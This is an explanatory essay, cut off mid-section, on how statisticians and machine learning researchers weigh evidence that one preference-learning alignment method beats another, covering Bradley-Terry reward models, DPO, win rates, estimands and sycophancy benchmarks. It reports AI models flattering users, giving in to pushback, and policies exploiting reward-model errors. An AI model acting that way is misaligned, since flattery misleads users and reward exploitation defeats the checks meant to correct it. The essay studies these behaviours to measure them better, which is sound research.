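# How statisticians and machine learning researchers judge evidence about alignment methods

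## Two research traditions and the claim they are asked to judge

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people want them to. For language models, the programs behind chatbots, much of that effort goes into training. Developers collect human judgments of which of two answers is better, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the better ones. There are many methods for doing this, and a paper that introduces a new one usually claims, in some form, that method A aligns a model better than method B.

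Before believing that method A is better than method B, a statistician would want to know which quantity "better" refers to, whether the data could reveal that quantity even in principle, and how far off the estimate might be. A machine learning researcher would want to see A beat B on a test that everybody uses. Both habits are older than language models. The specific evidence each researcher would ask for here depends on what A and B do to a model.

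### How a model learns from preferences

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers call $\pi$ a policy. Before preference learning starts, developers train the model on a great deal of text and usually on examples of good answers. The resulting model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

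The next step is to collect comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is wise to check a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. This comparison gives one data point, which consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Two different models wrote the responses here, but more often the reference policy writes both. The data point doesn't include the reason for the choice, which may have been accuracy, caution or just length.

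To get from choices to something a computer can maximize, most methods assume that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

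Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Scores of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as scores of 102 and 101, so no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the scores.

Nobody observes $r$, so developers fit it. They take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole until the $n$ recorded choices are as probable as possible:

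$$\widehat r=\arg\max_r \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

The result is a reward model. Liu and colleagues point out that if developers train only the last layer, this is logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two responses. A model such as LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of these features.

With a reward model in hand, developers train the policy to produce responses that score well. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation and the policy drifts towards responses that exploit its mistakes. So the objective includes a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

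$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the new policy, and it is zero when the two policies agree. $\tau$ controls how strongly training penalizes divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model to them, and training the policy with this penalty together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

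Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model. The trick is algebraic. The penalized objective has an exact solution, in which each response keeps its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its score:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\tau\log Z(x)$. Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Only differences count there, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels:

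$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the recorded choices. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the formula predicts that people choose the preferred response 80% of the time with $\tau=1$, but only 53% of the time with $\tau=0.1$. With a small $\tau$, the policy therefore has to move much further from its starting point to fit the same data.

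In theory, RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, comparisons are unlimited and cover every response, and the policy can take any form. Real training meets none of these conditions, so the claim that DPO aligns a model better than RLHF has to be tested empirically. It is a fair example of the claim about A and B.

The usual way to settle it is the win rate. A tester draws prompts, has model A and model B each answer every one, and asks a judge which answer is better. The judge may be a person or, more cheaply, another language model (an LLM judge). The win rate is the share of comparisons that A wins, and it estimates

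$$W(A,B)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi_A(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim\pi_B(\cdot\mid x)}\;P(y\succ y'\mid x)$$

If A's answer wins 540 of 1,000 comparisons, its win rate is 54%. Researchers have then used preferences for both training and testing.

### Breiman's two cultures

The best-known description of the divide between the two traditions came from a statistician, Leo Breiman, who had left academic probability, spent thirteen years as a consultant, and joined the statistics department at Berkeley in 1980. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outputs. People analyze data either to predict future outputs or to learn how the box works, and Breiman described two cultures with different approaches to these goals. People in the data modeling culture assume a random mechanism inside the box, such as a linear regression, estimate its parameters,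 and check whether the model fits. People in the algorithmic modeling culture treat the inside as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and judge it by its accuracy on data not used to fit it. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and 2% in the second, along with many people in other fields, but these percentages were guesses, which he labeled as estimates.

His own allegiance came from consulting. In one project, for the US Environmental Protection Agency, he tried to predict the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables, fitting on five years of data and testing on the following two. The project failed because there were too many false alarms. In another, he tried to tell from a compound's mass spectrum whether it contained chlorine. He set aside 5,000 of his 30,000 compounds for testing and built a decision tree out of 1,500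 yes-no questions. It was right 95% of the time, both on compounds with chlorine and on those without. When he described the decision tree method to a prominent statistician from Berkeley, the statistician first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

Breiman argued that when an analyst fits a model and draws conclusions from it, those conclusions describe the model's mechanism and apply to nature only as far as the model resembles it. He described a study of faculty salaries in which a regression with 25 other variables gave a gender coefficient significant at the 5% level. Readers took this as strong evidence of discrimination, although nobody had asked whether the data could answer the question. He also distrusted the standard checks. In a simulation with seven input variables, the usual tests of fit did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved.

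The Bradley-Terry formula is a data model in this sense. A reader from the first culture will ask whether people's choices really follow from a single hidden score, while a reader from the second will ask whether the policy trained with the formula wins. Breiman's warning applies to the first kind of conclusion, because a fitted reward describes the formula's scores, and describes people only if the formula does. The warning does not apply to the second kind, but only because that kind claims less.

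Bradic and Zhu (2021), in *Comments on Leo Breiman's paper*, recall that statisticians met the paper with a little optimism, some skepticism and "plenty of disbelief". In a comment printed with the paper, the British statistician David Cox thought Breiman's target was partly a caricature but had enough truth in it to be worth having. His more substantial objection was that Breiman started from data rather than from a question or a hypothesis. *Remembering Leo Breiman* recounts this objection with approval. Bradley Efron of Stanford replied that "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes". Bruce Hoadley of the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, whose business was prediction, applauded the paper. Twenty years later, Kass, in *The Two Cultures*, still found Breiman's observations important but his analysis wrong, because it made prediction primary and explanation secondary and so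 took one part of science for the whole.

Cox's objection seems the one most worth keeping for alignment. Researchers predicting ozone already know what counts as a correct prediction, but those comparing two aligned models must first decide what would make one better than the other, and they can't learn that from a test set.

### The common task

Breiman told statisticians to pay attention to machine learning, but David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, thought Breiman had missed what made it work. In *50 Years of Data Science*, Donoho (2017) credited a way of organizing research that the linguist Mark Liberman had named the Common Task Framework. The framework requires a public set of training data with the right answers attached, competitors who all try to learn a prediction rule from that data, and a referee who runs each submitted rule on test data the competitors have never seen and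 reports the score automatically.

The arrangement grew out of distrust. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American research on machine translation, found it full of "glamor and deceit", and more or less ended its funding for decades. The field revived when a group at IBM showed measurable improvement using Canadian parliamentary records in English and French. By the late 1980s the US defense research agency DARPA had adopted the common task for translation, with a government standards body holding the test data. DARPA later used versions of the common task for fingerprints, speaker identification and much else. In Liberman's summary, error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year towards some floor, and most of the progress comes from many small gains. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* states the rule for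 competitors: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set."

An observer can see that a method scored higher without understanding it or trusting its inventor. This is an advantage over the data modeling culture, where a reader has to assess the assumptions. Donoho wrote that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the framework systematically. This suggests that the framework helps, but those fields may have been easier to begin with, since a common task is only possible where people can agree on right answers and score them by machine. Winning also does not guarantee that a method will be used. Donoho argued that a winning rule is essentially ready for use, but added in a footnote that Netflix never put into service the algorithm that won its million-dollar contest for predicting film choices.

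Six years later, Donoho (2023) widened the argument in *Data Science at the Singularity*. He attributed the speed of recent progress in machine learning to three practices that had matured together: sharing data, sharing code that anyone can rerun, and holding open challenges with a public leaderboard. Where all three are routine, a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something, and post the result. He called this "frictionless reproducibility". In his account, fields that lack one of the three move more slowly. The Netflix contest had shared data and a score, but contestants did not generally share code, and challenges in clinical medicine often have to keep patient data private.

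He also inferred that, given the same money and contests, some other technique would have filled the same role if deep learning had not won the ImageNet image recognition contest in 2012 and the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) had not appeared in 2017. His evidence is that contests had driven earlier techniques from poor to human-level performance on faces, fingerprints and voices, and that, as later work showed, a quite different design could have matched the 2012 winner's improvement. This makes his claim plausible for image recognition, but it is still a guess for language models because nobody can rerun that history.

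The *Harvard Data Science Review* printed the article with sixteen replies, which Andrew Gelman lists in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*. Gelman is a statistician at Columbia who has spent years on the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings in psychology and neighboring fields do not hold up when others repeat the study. In his own reply, *Hopes and Limitations of Reproducible Statistics and Machine Learning* (2024), he agrees that reproducibility is worth a great deal of effort but denies that it guarantees quality, since honest and open researchers can produce results that do not last. He adds that if incentives require every student in a large laboratory to have several breakthroughs a year, one way to get them is to tune a method to the problem at hand and leave the tuning out of the paper. He also calls competitions narrow in scope, and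 thinks Donoho could not mean that research without all three practices falls short of being "truly empirical science", since that would disqualify nearly all research before the last decade. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University whose comments Gelman reprinted alongside the list, agrees that the shared machinery has helped but finds it hard to tell how much of the apparent success is overfitting to standard benchmarks.

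Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote one of the other replies, *The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility*, and returned to the theme in *Metascience of pull requests* (Recht, 2025). There he argues that open data, rerunnable code and competitive testing have been the main drivers of the field's progress, and that the field has mostly gotten bad advice from classical inferential statistics (significance tests, error bars and the theory behind them). He sees a machine learning paper as an advertisement for a piece of code. Readers don't need ninety pages of proofs and robustness checks because they can try the code and judge it themselves. He doubts the dire warnings about testing many hypotheses on the same data because training on one set and testing on another has been successful. It is indeed a puzzle why rankings on heavily reused test sets have held up. His one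 demand is for stronger norms of openness in code, data and models.

That demand is harder to meet for alignment than for image recognition. Recht complains that outsiders learn little from prompting a closed commercial model, and that even training an open-weights model further has limited value when nobody outside the company knows what went into it. His alternative to statistics works best when the developer has published everything, which the developers of the most widely used language models have not done.

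### Whether language models need statistics

The most direct case for the other side comes from Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania. Su (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, revised in January 2026, makes two arguments. The first is that language models are random. They draw each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and anyone who relies on those answers needs to know how much they vary. The second is that the models are opaque. They have up to nearly a trillion parameters, many quite different designs work about equally well, and practice changes faster than theory can follow. Nobody can derive a model's behavior from first principles, so researchers have to infer it from inputs and outputs, much as biologists do with organisms. Su sees statistics contributing to RLHF and evaluation,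 among other areas. In RLHF, comparisons are costly, and experimental design could make better use of them. In evaluation, he likens tuning a model to a benchmark to p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one comes out significant. He predicts a "mosaic" of methods for separate problems rather than a grand unified theory.

For A and B, the argument from randomness is weaker than the argument from opacity. A tester can have each model answer the same prompt a hundred times and average out the noise from sampling, but this doesn't remove the variation that comes from the choice of prompts and judges. The argument from opacity still proves less than Su wants it to. If we can learn about a model's behavior only from its inputs and outputs, we have to test it, but a leaderboard is also such a test. Inferential statistics adds an account of how well the tested cases represent the untested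 ones. The value of that account depends on whether its assumptions hold, which is the issue Breiman raised.

The contrary view is that language models advanced through scale and trial and error. Su cites its most famous statement, Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Sutton argues that lasting progress in AI has come from more computation and data and not from building in human knowledge. Sutton wrote that "statistics and computation" came to dominate the field, but Su concedes that "statistics" there covers neural networks and everything else that learns from data, so the essay gives little support to inferential statistics in particular. Su also grants that designers work by trial and error. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, argues more bluntly that the big ideas of the past fifteen years, from larger networks to attention mechanisms, came from researchers'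 sense of what felt right, while conference committees fussed over procedure. He points to the checklist that authors must complete for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, where a single line about error bars in 2021 had become a long paragraph of instructions by 2024. He concludes that statistics is "a bunch of arbitrary rules we use for approval".

Hullman (2025), in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, asked why some machine learning researchers dismiss this kind of reporting. She does not favor significance tests either. But she objects that papers claim a method is superior and should replace what came before, not just that it won in a couple of scenarios, and a claim that broad needs some statement of uncertainty. An anonymous commenter answered that overgeneralizing is a systematic error, which error bars for sampling do not reveal.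 Recht endorses the same point, and it is a good one, because a win rate can be very precise and still come from the wrong prompts.

Gelman (2025) tried to reconcile the two sides in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*. He observed that Su asks in his title whether language models "need" statistics but argues in his abstract only that they would benefit from it, and that Recht had judged a whole discipline by a bad checklist. Models work without new statistical foundations, so they do not need them, but they could still benefit from them. Su replied in the comments that by "need" he meant a prerequisite. He argued that a model is fit for certain uses only if it is trustworthy, and that because its outputs are random, no deterministic check can establish that it is.

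This reply narrows the dispute a good deal. Recht is mostly talking about how a field finds better methods, and the record supports him on that. A field can move fast even when many of its papers are wrong, as long as other researchers try the code and drop what fails. Su is talking about how anyone comes to know that a given model will behave, which is closer to what a reader of "A aligns a model better than B" wants to know. The speed of the field is weak evidence about any one such claim.

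### How separate the two groups are

The two communities overlap heavily, and most of what people say about their differences is inferred from what papers report and leave out, and from what journals and conferences ask for. "Statisticians" and "machine learning researchers" here refer to tendencies in how researchers work. Two statisticians, Breiman and Donoho, have been the leading advocates of machine learning's way of working. Su calls the boundary between the inferential and predictive cultures "often blurry", notes that younger computer scientists often have solid statistical training, and wants statisticians to adopt the code and data sharing that Recht prizes.

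Joint work is common too. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which Donoho co-wrote, proposes that machine learning conferences open a track for refutations and critiques. Hullman and Gelman joined computer scientists from Princeton in *Worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) to compare failures of replication in psychology with those in machine learning. The statistics journal *Stat* published a special issue on language models in December 2025, and the announcement, *Statistics for Large Language Models and Large Language Models for Statistics* (Stats & Data Science Views, 2025), lists Su among the guest editors. Machine learning researchers also get stern advice from their own side. Williams, writing from a school of informatics, finds in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (2026) that such comparisons are "often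 poorly done" and tells researchers to begin by clarifying the question they want to answer, which is close to what Cox told Breiman.

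## Stating what is being claimed: a defined quantity or a test score

Drug regulators have turned the advice to start from the question into a procedure. Under the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), which experts from regulators and industry agreed on internationally, a company planning a trial first writes down its estimand, the exact quantity it wants to estimate. It specifies the treatment and the alternative, the patient population, the variable to record for each patient, and the summary that turns individual results into one comparison. It also states how it will handle events during treatment that change what a measurement means, such as a patient adding a second drug. The company chooses what data to collect and how to analyze them only after it has defined the estimand. The guidance warns against letting the data and the analysis determine the question.

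*What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article in the *American Sociological Review*, makes the same demand of every quantitative study and adds that the quantity should be defined outside any statistical model. The gender coefficient in Breiman's salary example has no such definition, since it exists only inside a regression. The win rate $W(A,B)$ can be defined without a model, because it depends on which answers people would choose, whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is right. But it isn't an estimand until someone specifies which prompts and which people.

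### Turning "better aligned" into a quantity

The variable is the hardest part to specify, because people disagree about what alignment is. In a 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman agreed that the term is nebulous when it refers to the broad goal of fitting models to human values. She noted that the annotators in standard RLHF often have no special experience and work from loose criteria such as "most helpful" or "least harmful". Researchers in human-computer interaction start instead from what different groups of users need, and don't expect them all to want the same thing. One reader of her post defined alignment as what separates an AI that can copy a strawberry cell for cell from one that can do so without also destroying the world. It is hard to imagine a single test that would cover both that definition and users' needs. Hullman compared the help her colleagues could offer to that of a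 consulting statistician, who is often most useful in getting the client to rethink the objective. A client who hopes that a clever technique will rescue a messy dataset may learn that the goal requires different data.

Suppose the researchers do settle on one kind of failure. For a method $M$ and a group $g$ of conversations, the failure rate is

$$q_g(M)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho_g,\;y\sim\pi_M(\cdot\mid x)}\,h(x,y)$$

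where $\rho_g$ is the distribution of prompts in the group, $\pi_M$ is the policy that the method produces, and $h(x,y)$ is the share of judges who would call response $y$ a failure. Each symbol stands for a decision. The prompts may come from an exam, from volunteers or from the logs of a product, and last year's logs differ from next year's.

The judges may be users, experts or the general public. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire that people used to rate chatbot conversations about personal and moral topics. Higher ratings for excitement, one facet of sycophancy, were associated with more trust in the chatbot and a stronger intention to use it. Users who say which chatbot they like may therefore favor some behavior that a stricter panel would mark as flattery.

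The policy includes its sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is drawn. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that a model which gives in to a user on 20% of random draws can show a rate of 0% when it always takes the most probable token. "Method A" may mean either the one model that the researchers trained or the method in general, which would produce a somewhat different model from other data or another starting point. The choice of B matters just as much, since beating the reference policy is usually easier than beating a well-tuned rival.

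Refusals raise the same problem as a patient who adds a second drug. If A declines to answer, a researcher can count that as a failure, count it as a success, or leave the question out, and has to specify which when defining the estimand.

### Three meanings of "less sycophantic"

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose expert judges decide what counts as sycophantic, and A and B have the following invented rates.

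| Conversations | Share of real use | Rate under A | Rate under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Advice on the user's own plans | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| Health questions | 10% | 20% | 40% |

One researcher cares about factual accuracy, another about the average conversation, and another about the group that fares worst. With $w_g$ for a group's share of real use, they want to know

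$$\theta_{\text{fact}}=q_{\text{fact}}(A)-q_{\text{fact}}(B)=10\%-20\%=-10\text{ points}$$

$$\theta_{\text{use}}=\sum_g w_g\,\big[q_g(A)-q_g(B)\big]=23\%-19\%=+4\text{ points}$$

$$\theta_{\text{worst}}=\max_g q_g(A)-\max_g q_g(B)=30\%-40\%=-10\text{ points}$$

A negative number favors A, so A is less sycophantic on factual questions and in the worst group, while B is less sycophantic on average. More testing would not resolve this disagreement, because the rates are already exact. B does better on average only because most conversations are about users' plans. If health questions stay at 10% of use, the two methods tie on average when advice makes up 44%, and A does better on all three quantities when advice makes up less.

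Averages also hide rare disasters. If A encourages a user to stop taking a needed medicine in 3 of every 10,000 conversations and B does so in 1, their averages barely differ, but over a million conversations A produces about 300 cases and B about 100. A developer worried about such cases needs to define their rate as a separate estimand. A test with 1,000 prompts will probably produce no such cases.

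### What a benchmark settles by default

Machine learning researchers seldom write any of this out. They pick a benchmark, and its builders' choices become the definition. In SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark from 2025, a model answers mathematics and medical questions, a scripted user objects, and a second language model judges whether the answer has changed. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right both count as sycophancy. According to *PARROT* (2025), which introduces another sycophancy benchmark, SycEval's overall rate was near 58%, and most of the changes went from a wrong answer to a right one. Much of that rate therefore comes from models accepting a correction, which many users would call good behavior. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a different design, SycoDrift, which labels each user claim as valid or invalid so that a grader can tell deserved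 agreement from flattery.

The wording of a test can also affect its score. SycEval reported that in mathematics, models give in more often when the objection comes before their answer (61.75%) than after it (56.52%). Gupta and colleagues noticed that in the two mildest of SycEval's four kinds of objection, only the early version named an alternative answer. They wrote a late objection that also named one and tested it on small open models. Naming an answer raised the share of responses that followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. When early and late objections were matched on whether they named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five setups.

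They then moved the instruction on how to format the reply from the objection to the question. On the same 36 questions, this made one model give in 19 points more often and another 8 points less often. SycEval tested commercial models, so the effects may differ in size there. But if moving one sentence can shift two models' results in opposite directions, it can also change which of them ranks higher.

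The choice of questions is a less visible default. A test of whether a model abandons correct answers can use only questions that the model first got right, and these differ between A and B. If A gets only the easy questions right, the test applies pressure only where A's confidence is probably highest. The FDA guidance warns against the same kind of mismatched comparison in trials, where patients who stop taking the drug may differ from those who stop taking the control. Gupta and colleagues compared their two models on questions that both had answered correctly and found a 19-point rise. On all the questions that the first model had answered correctly, the rise was only 14 points.

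Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring sycophancy, from asking the model "Are you sure?" to describing the user and checking whether its answers change. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic, and they suggest that studies that don't measure this use a plainer term like "agreeableness bias". The different measures also don't agree well. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), two related metrics, the sycophancy rate and the regression rate, had a correlation of only 0.51 across models. *PARROT* reports correlations below 0.3 among the tests in the Syco-bench benchmark.

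Other benchmarks have similar gaps. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Of the papers, 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and alignment benchmarks often tried to measure contested ideas such as harmlessness. Developers took all their questions from data that was easy to get for 12% of the benchmarks, and some of their questions from such data for another 27%.

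### From a score to a conclusion

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property in its name. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow the idea from psychological testing and treat validity as belonging to a conclusion rather than to a test. Their scheme is

$$\text{scores}\;\wedge\;\text{assumptions}\;\rightarrow\;\text{conclusion}$$

A researcher states the conclusion, lists the assumptions that would make it follow, gathers evidence for and against each assumption, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The example below applies these steps to a benchmark on which A gives in less often than B.

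| Validity | Conclusion | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | A would also give in less often on new questions of the same kind | The test data had no influence on either model; the questions are independent draws from one distribution; there are enough of them |
| External | A would also do better on other sycophancy tests | Results hold across related tests, kinds of data and scoring rules |
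| Content | A is less sycophantic | The task and the questions cover what the word means, and the score reflects it |
| Consequential | A is the better model to deploy | The score weighs mistakes as users would, and the test resembles the application |
| Auxiliary | No method can do better than this | The methods tried were diverse enough, and the data included everything relevant |

Stronger conclusions generally depend on the assumptions behind the weaker ones too. Much of the statistical theory of test sets concerns the internal row, while a claim about alignment belongs in the content row or a stronger one. The consequential row concerns validity beyond the test, which needs evidence from actual use.

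Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate the auxiliary row with a contest to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. All 160 submitted models did badly, with the best scoring 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They argue that this doesn't show lives are unpredictable, because the data covered only about 4,200 families and left out influences such as support from outside the family. Similarly, the failure of a few methods doesn't show that preference learning can't cure sycophancy.

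Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for evidence on the external and content rows by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two tests of the same concept should rank the models in a similar order. Tests of capabilities such as reasoning did, but safety tests often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between tests of the same concept were frequently near zero or negative. In a subset of the tests, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than those on other bias tests. In a BBQ-style question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell, and a model may get it wrong because of prejudice or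 poor reasoning. A training method that improved only reasoning could therefore appear to reduce bias.

Weak correlations between the tests may mean that a word like "bias" covers several separate things, so Desai and colleagues don't treat them as proof that the tests are bad. Either way, a method that does better on one of these tests can't be assumed to do better on the others.

### Observed preferences or stated principles

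Sycophancy also causes a problem for the win rate that better prompts would not fix. Earlier research that Gupta and colleagues cite traced sycophancy to training, because human raters, and the models fitted to their choices, favor agreeable answers over correct ones. If the estimand is what people choose, a win for the sycophantic model may be the correct result.

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) oppose empirical alignment before deployment, including both RLHF and DPO. They describe alignment as changing a model's parameters, taking into account the distance between its behavior and a target. They call alignment empirical if the target is observed human behavior, and prescriptive if the target follows from axioms set beforehand.

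Their case rests on assumptions that survey statisticians would check and alignment researchers usually leave unstated. Annotators should represent the people whose preferences count, but they select themselves, and some skip sensitive questions. Their answers should reflect what they think, not a habit of agreeing or picking the first option. No unrecorded factor should explain a pattern in the data, or the model may learn a spurious link, such as one between race and occupation. Researchers should not use the same data to choose the target and to fit the model. Preferences should stay stable, but talking to chatbots may change them. Unlike ordinary sampling error, none of these problems shrinks as the dataset grows. In this view, training before deployment makes them worse because the biases become hard to separate from everything else the model has learned.

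Rodemann and colleagues would rather align models to stated principles. Where that is impractical, they would inspect the trained model with interpretability tools and correct it afterwards. Their main example of a principle is transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$ should prefer $x$ to $z$. People accept this rule but still break it, especially when there are many options, so a model that copies their choices also copies these inconsistencies. If a procedure assumes transitivity, the preference between $x$ and $z$ is inferred from the other two answers, without asking people for it. Constitutional AI, in which developers write guidelines for helpful and harmless behavior, applies the same approach on a larger scale.

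The two approaches are less distinct than this suggests. The Bradley-Terry model gives every response a single number, so the preferences it implies are always transitive, and ordinary RLHF already imposes the rule that Rodemann and colleagues recommend. Someone also has to choose the principles. Nearly everyone accepts transitivity, but it doesn't determine whether a model should praise a bad business plan. A developer needs a principle such as honesty to decide that, and has to weigh it against kindness. Groups with opposed preferences about answers are likely to disagree about that weighing too.

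Someone also has to check that a principle works, as Rodemann and colleagues' own case study shows. They compared two ways of picking tokens from the same model, GPT2-XL. DoubleExp scored higher on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human writing, by 87 to 83. Contrastive search scored higher on QText, which combines coherence with a lack of repetition, by 90 to 82. Human raters found contrastive search more coherent in 48% of comparisons and DoubleExp in 16%, and saw no difference in the rest. Rodemann and colleagues count this as support for principles, but their evidence is itself a set of observed human preferences. Those preferences went against the measure of similarity to human writing, and a method that learned from the raters' comparisons would presumably have favored contrastive search, as QText did.

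They answer the objection that principles need empirical testing by arguing that the burden of proof should fall on those who object wherever a principle offers clear, rule-based guarantees. That is fair for transitivity, which can be checked by logic, but it is hard to see what such a guarantee would look like for sycophancy. Their list of assumptions is more convincing than their remedy, and it is useful for stating an estimand because each item describes a way the data can misrepresent the people whose judgment is supposed to count.

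### The case for a shared score

A machine learning researcher can accept most of this and still prefer the benchmark. Two careful teams will define two different estimands, and then nobody can compare their results. A shared score, even a crude one, lets thousands of groups see which method is ahead. It also removes the temptation to pick the estimand that favors one's own method. Without a shared score, A's developers in the invented example would report the worst group and B's developers would report the average, and both would look rigorous.

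ImageNet is good evidence for this view. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe its odd definition of image classification. Of its 1,000 categories, 120 were breeds of dog. Each image had one official label, although about a fifth could plausibly have had several, and a model got credit if any of its five guesses matched. When researchers rebuilt the test with new images, the models did 11 to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also stayed largely the same on other image datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that the scores never measured how often models misclassify images in general, but that the rankings were good enough to track progress. A more careful definition probably wouldn't have helped computer vision much.

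This defense works only if rankings stay the same when the test changes, and the results of Desai and colleagues suggest that on safety they often don't. The top-ranked alignment method may then depend on which test the field happened to adopt. Freiesleben and Zezulka think benchmarks are best suited to specific, well-defined problems, and sycophancy is not yet one. With many benchmarks, researchers may be tempted to report only those that favor their method, which they can't do with a single score.

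Outsiders can find the mistakes in a shared test, which they can't do with a private definition. Gupta and colleagues could rebuild SycEval's comparison because they had its questions, templates and grading instructions. Desai and colleagues went further and released their models' outputs and scores for each question. With data like that, a reader who worries most about health questions can compute the worst-group rate, even if the published result is an average.

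## Asking whether preference data can reveal the quantity

Once researchers have defined an estimand, a statistician asks whether unlimited data of the kind they collect could reveal it. The data identify the estimand if, together with the stated assumptions, an unlimited amount would leave only one possible value. A statistician can show that the data don't identify it by describing two worlds that would produce exactly the same data but in which the estimand has different values. Neither more data of the same kind nor a better algorithm can tell these worlds apart, so the researchers have to collect a different kind of data, add an assumption or settle for a different quantity.

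Preference data are a hard case because developers want to know how good a response is but record only which of two responses somebody picked.

### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of Bradley-Terry scores, and that level can differ from prompt to prompt because people compare only responses to the same prompt. If a reward model gives 5 to an answer about taxes and 2 to a poem, that doesn't mean the tax answer is better. Liu and colleagues recommend either fixing the level by convention or using the scores only for the comparisons and rankings they imply. Training isn't affected, because a constant that depends only on the prompt is absorbed into the normalizing factor $Z(x)$ in the formula for the best policy.

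Estimating even the differences requires the right comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025), which introduces a way to learn how strongly people prefer one response to another, restates the classical condition for a fixed list of items, which is that however the list is divided into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. If the chess players of two towns never play each other, nobody can tell from their games how the towns compare. In preference learning almost every response is unique, so the comparisons have to be connected through features that responses share. A reward model trained on data without refusals will still score one, but that score is an extrapolation.

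### From choice rates to distances

To turn choice rates into differences in reward, one needs a link, the function $\Phi$ in

$$P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)=\Phi\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big)$$

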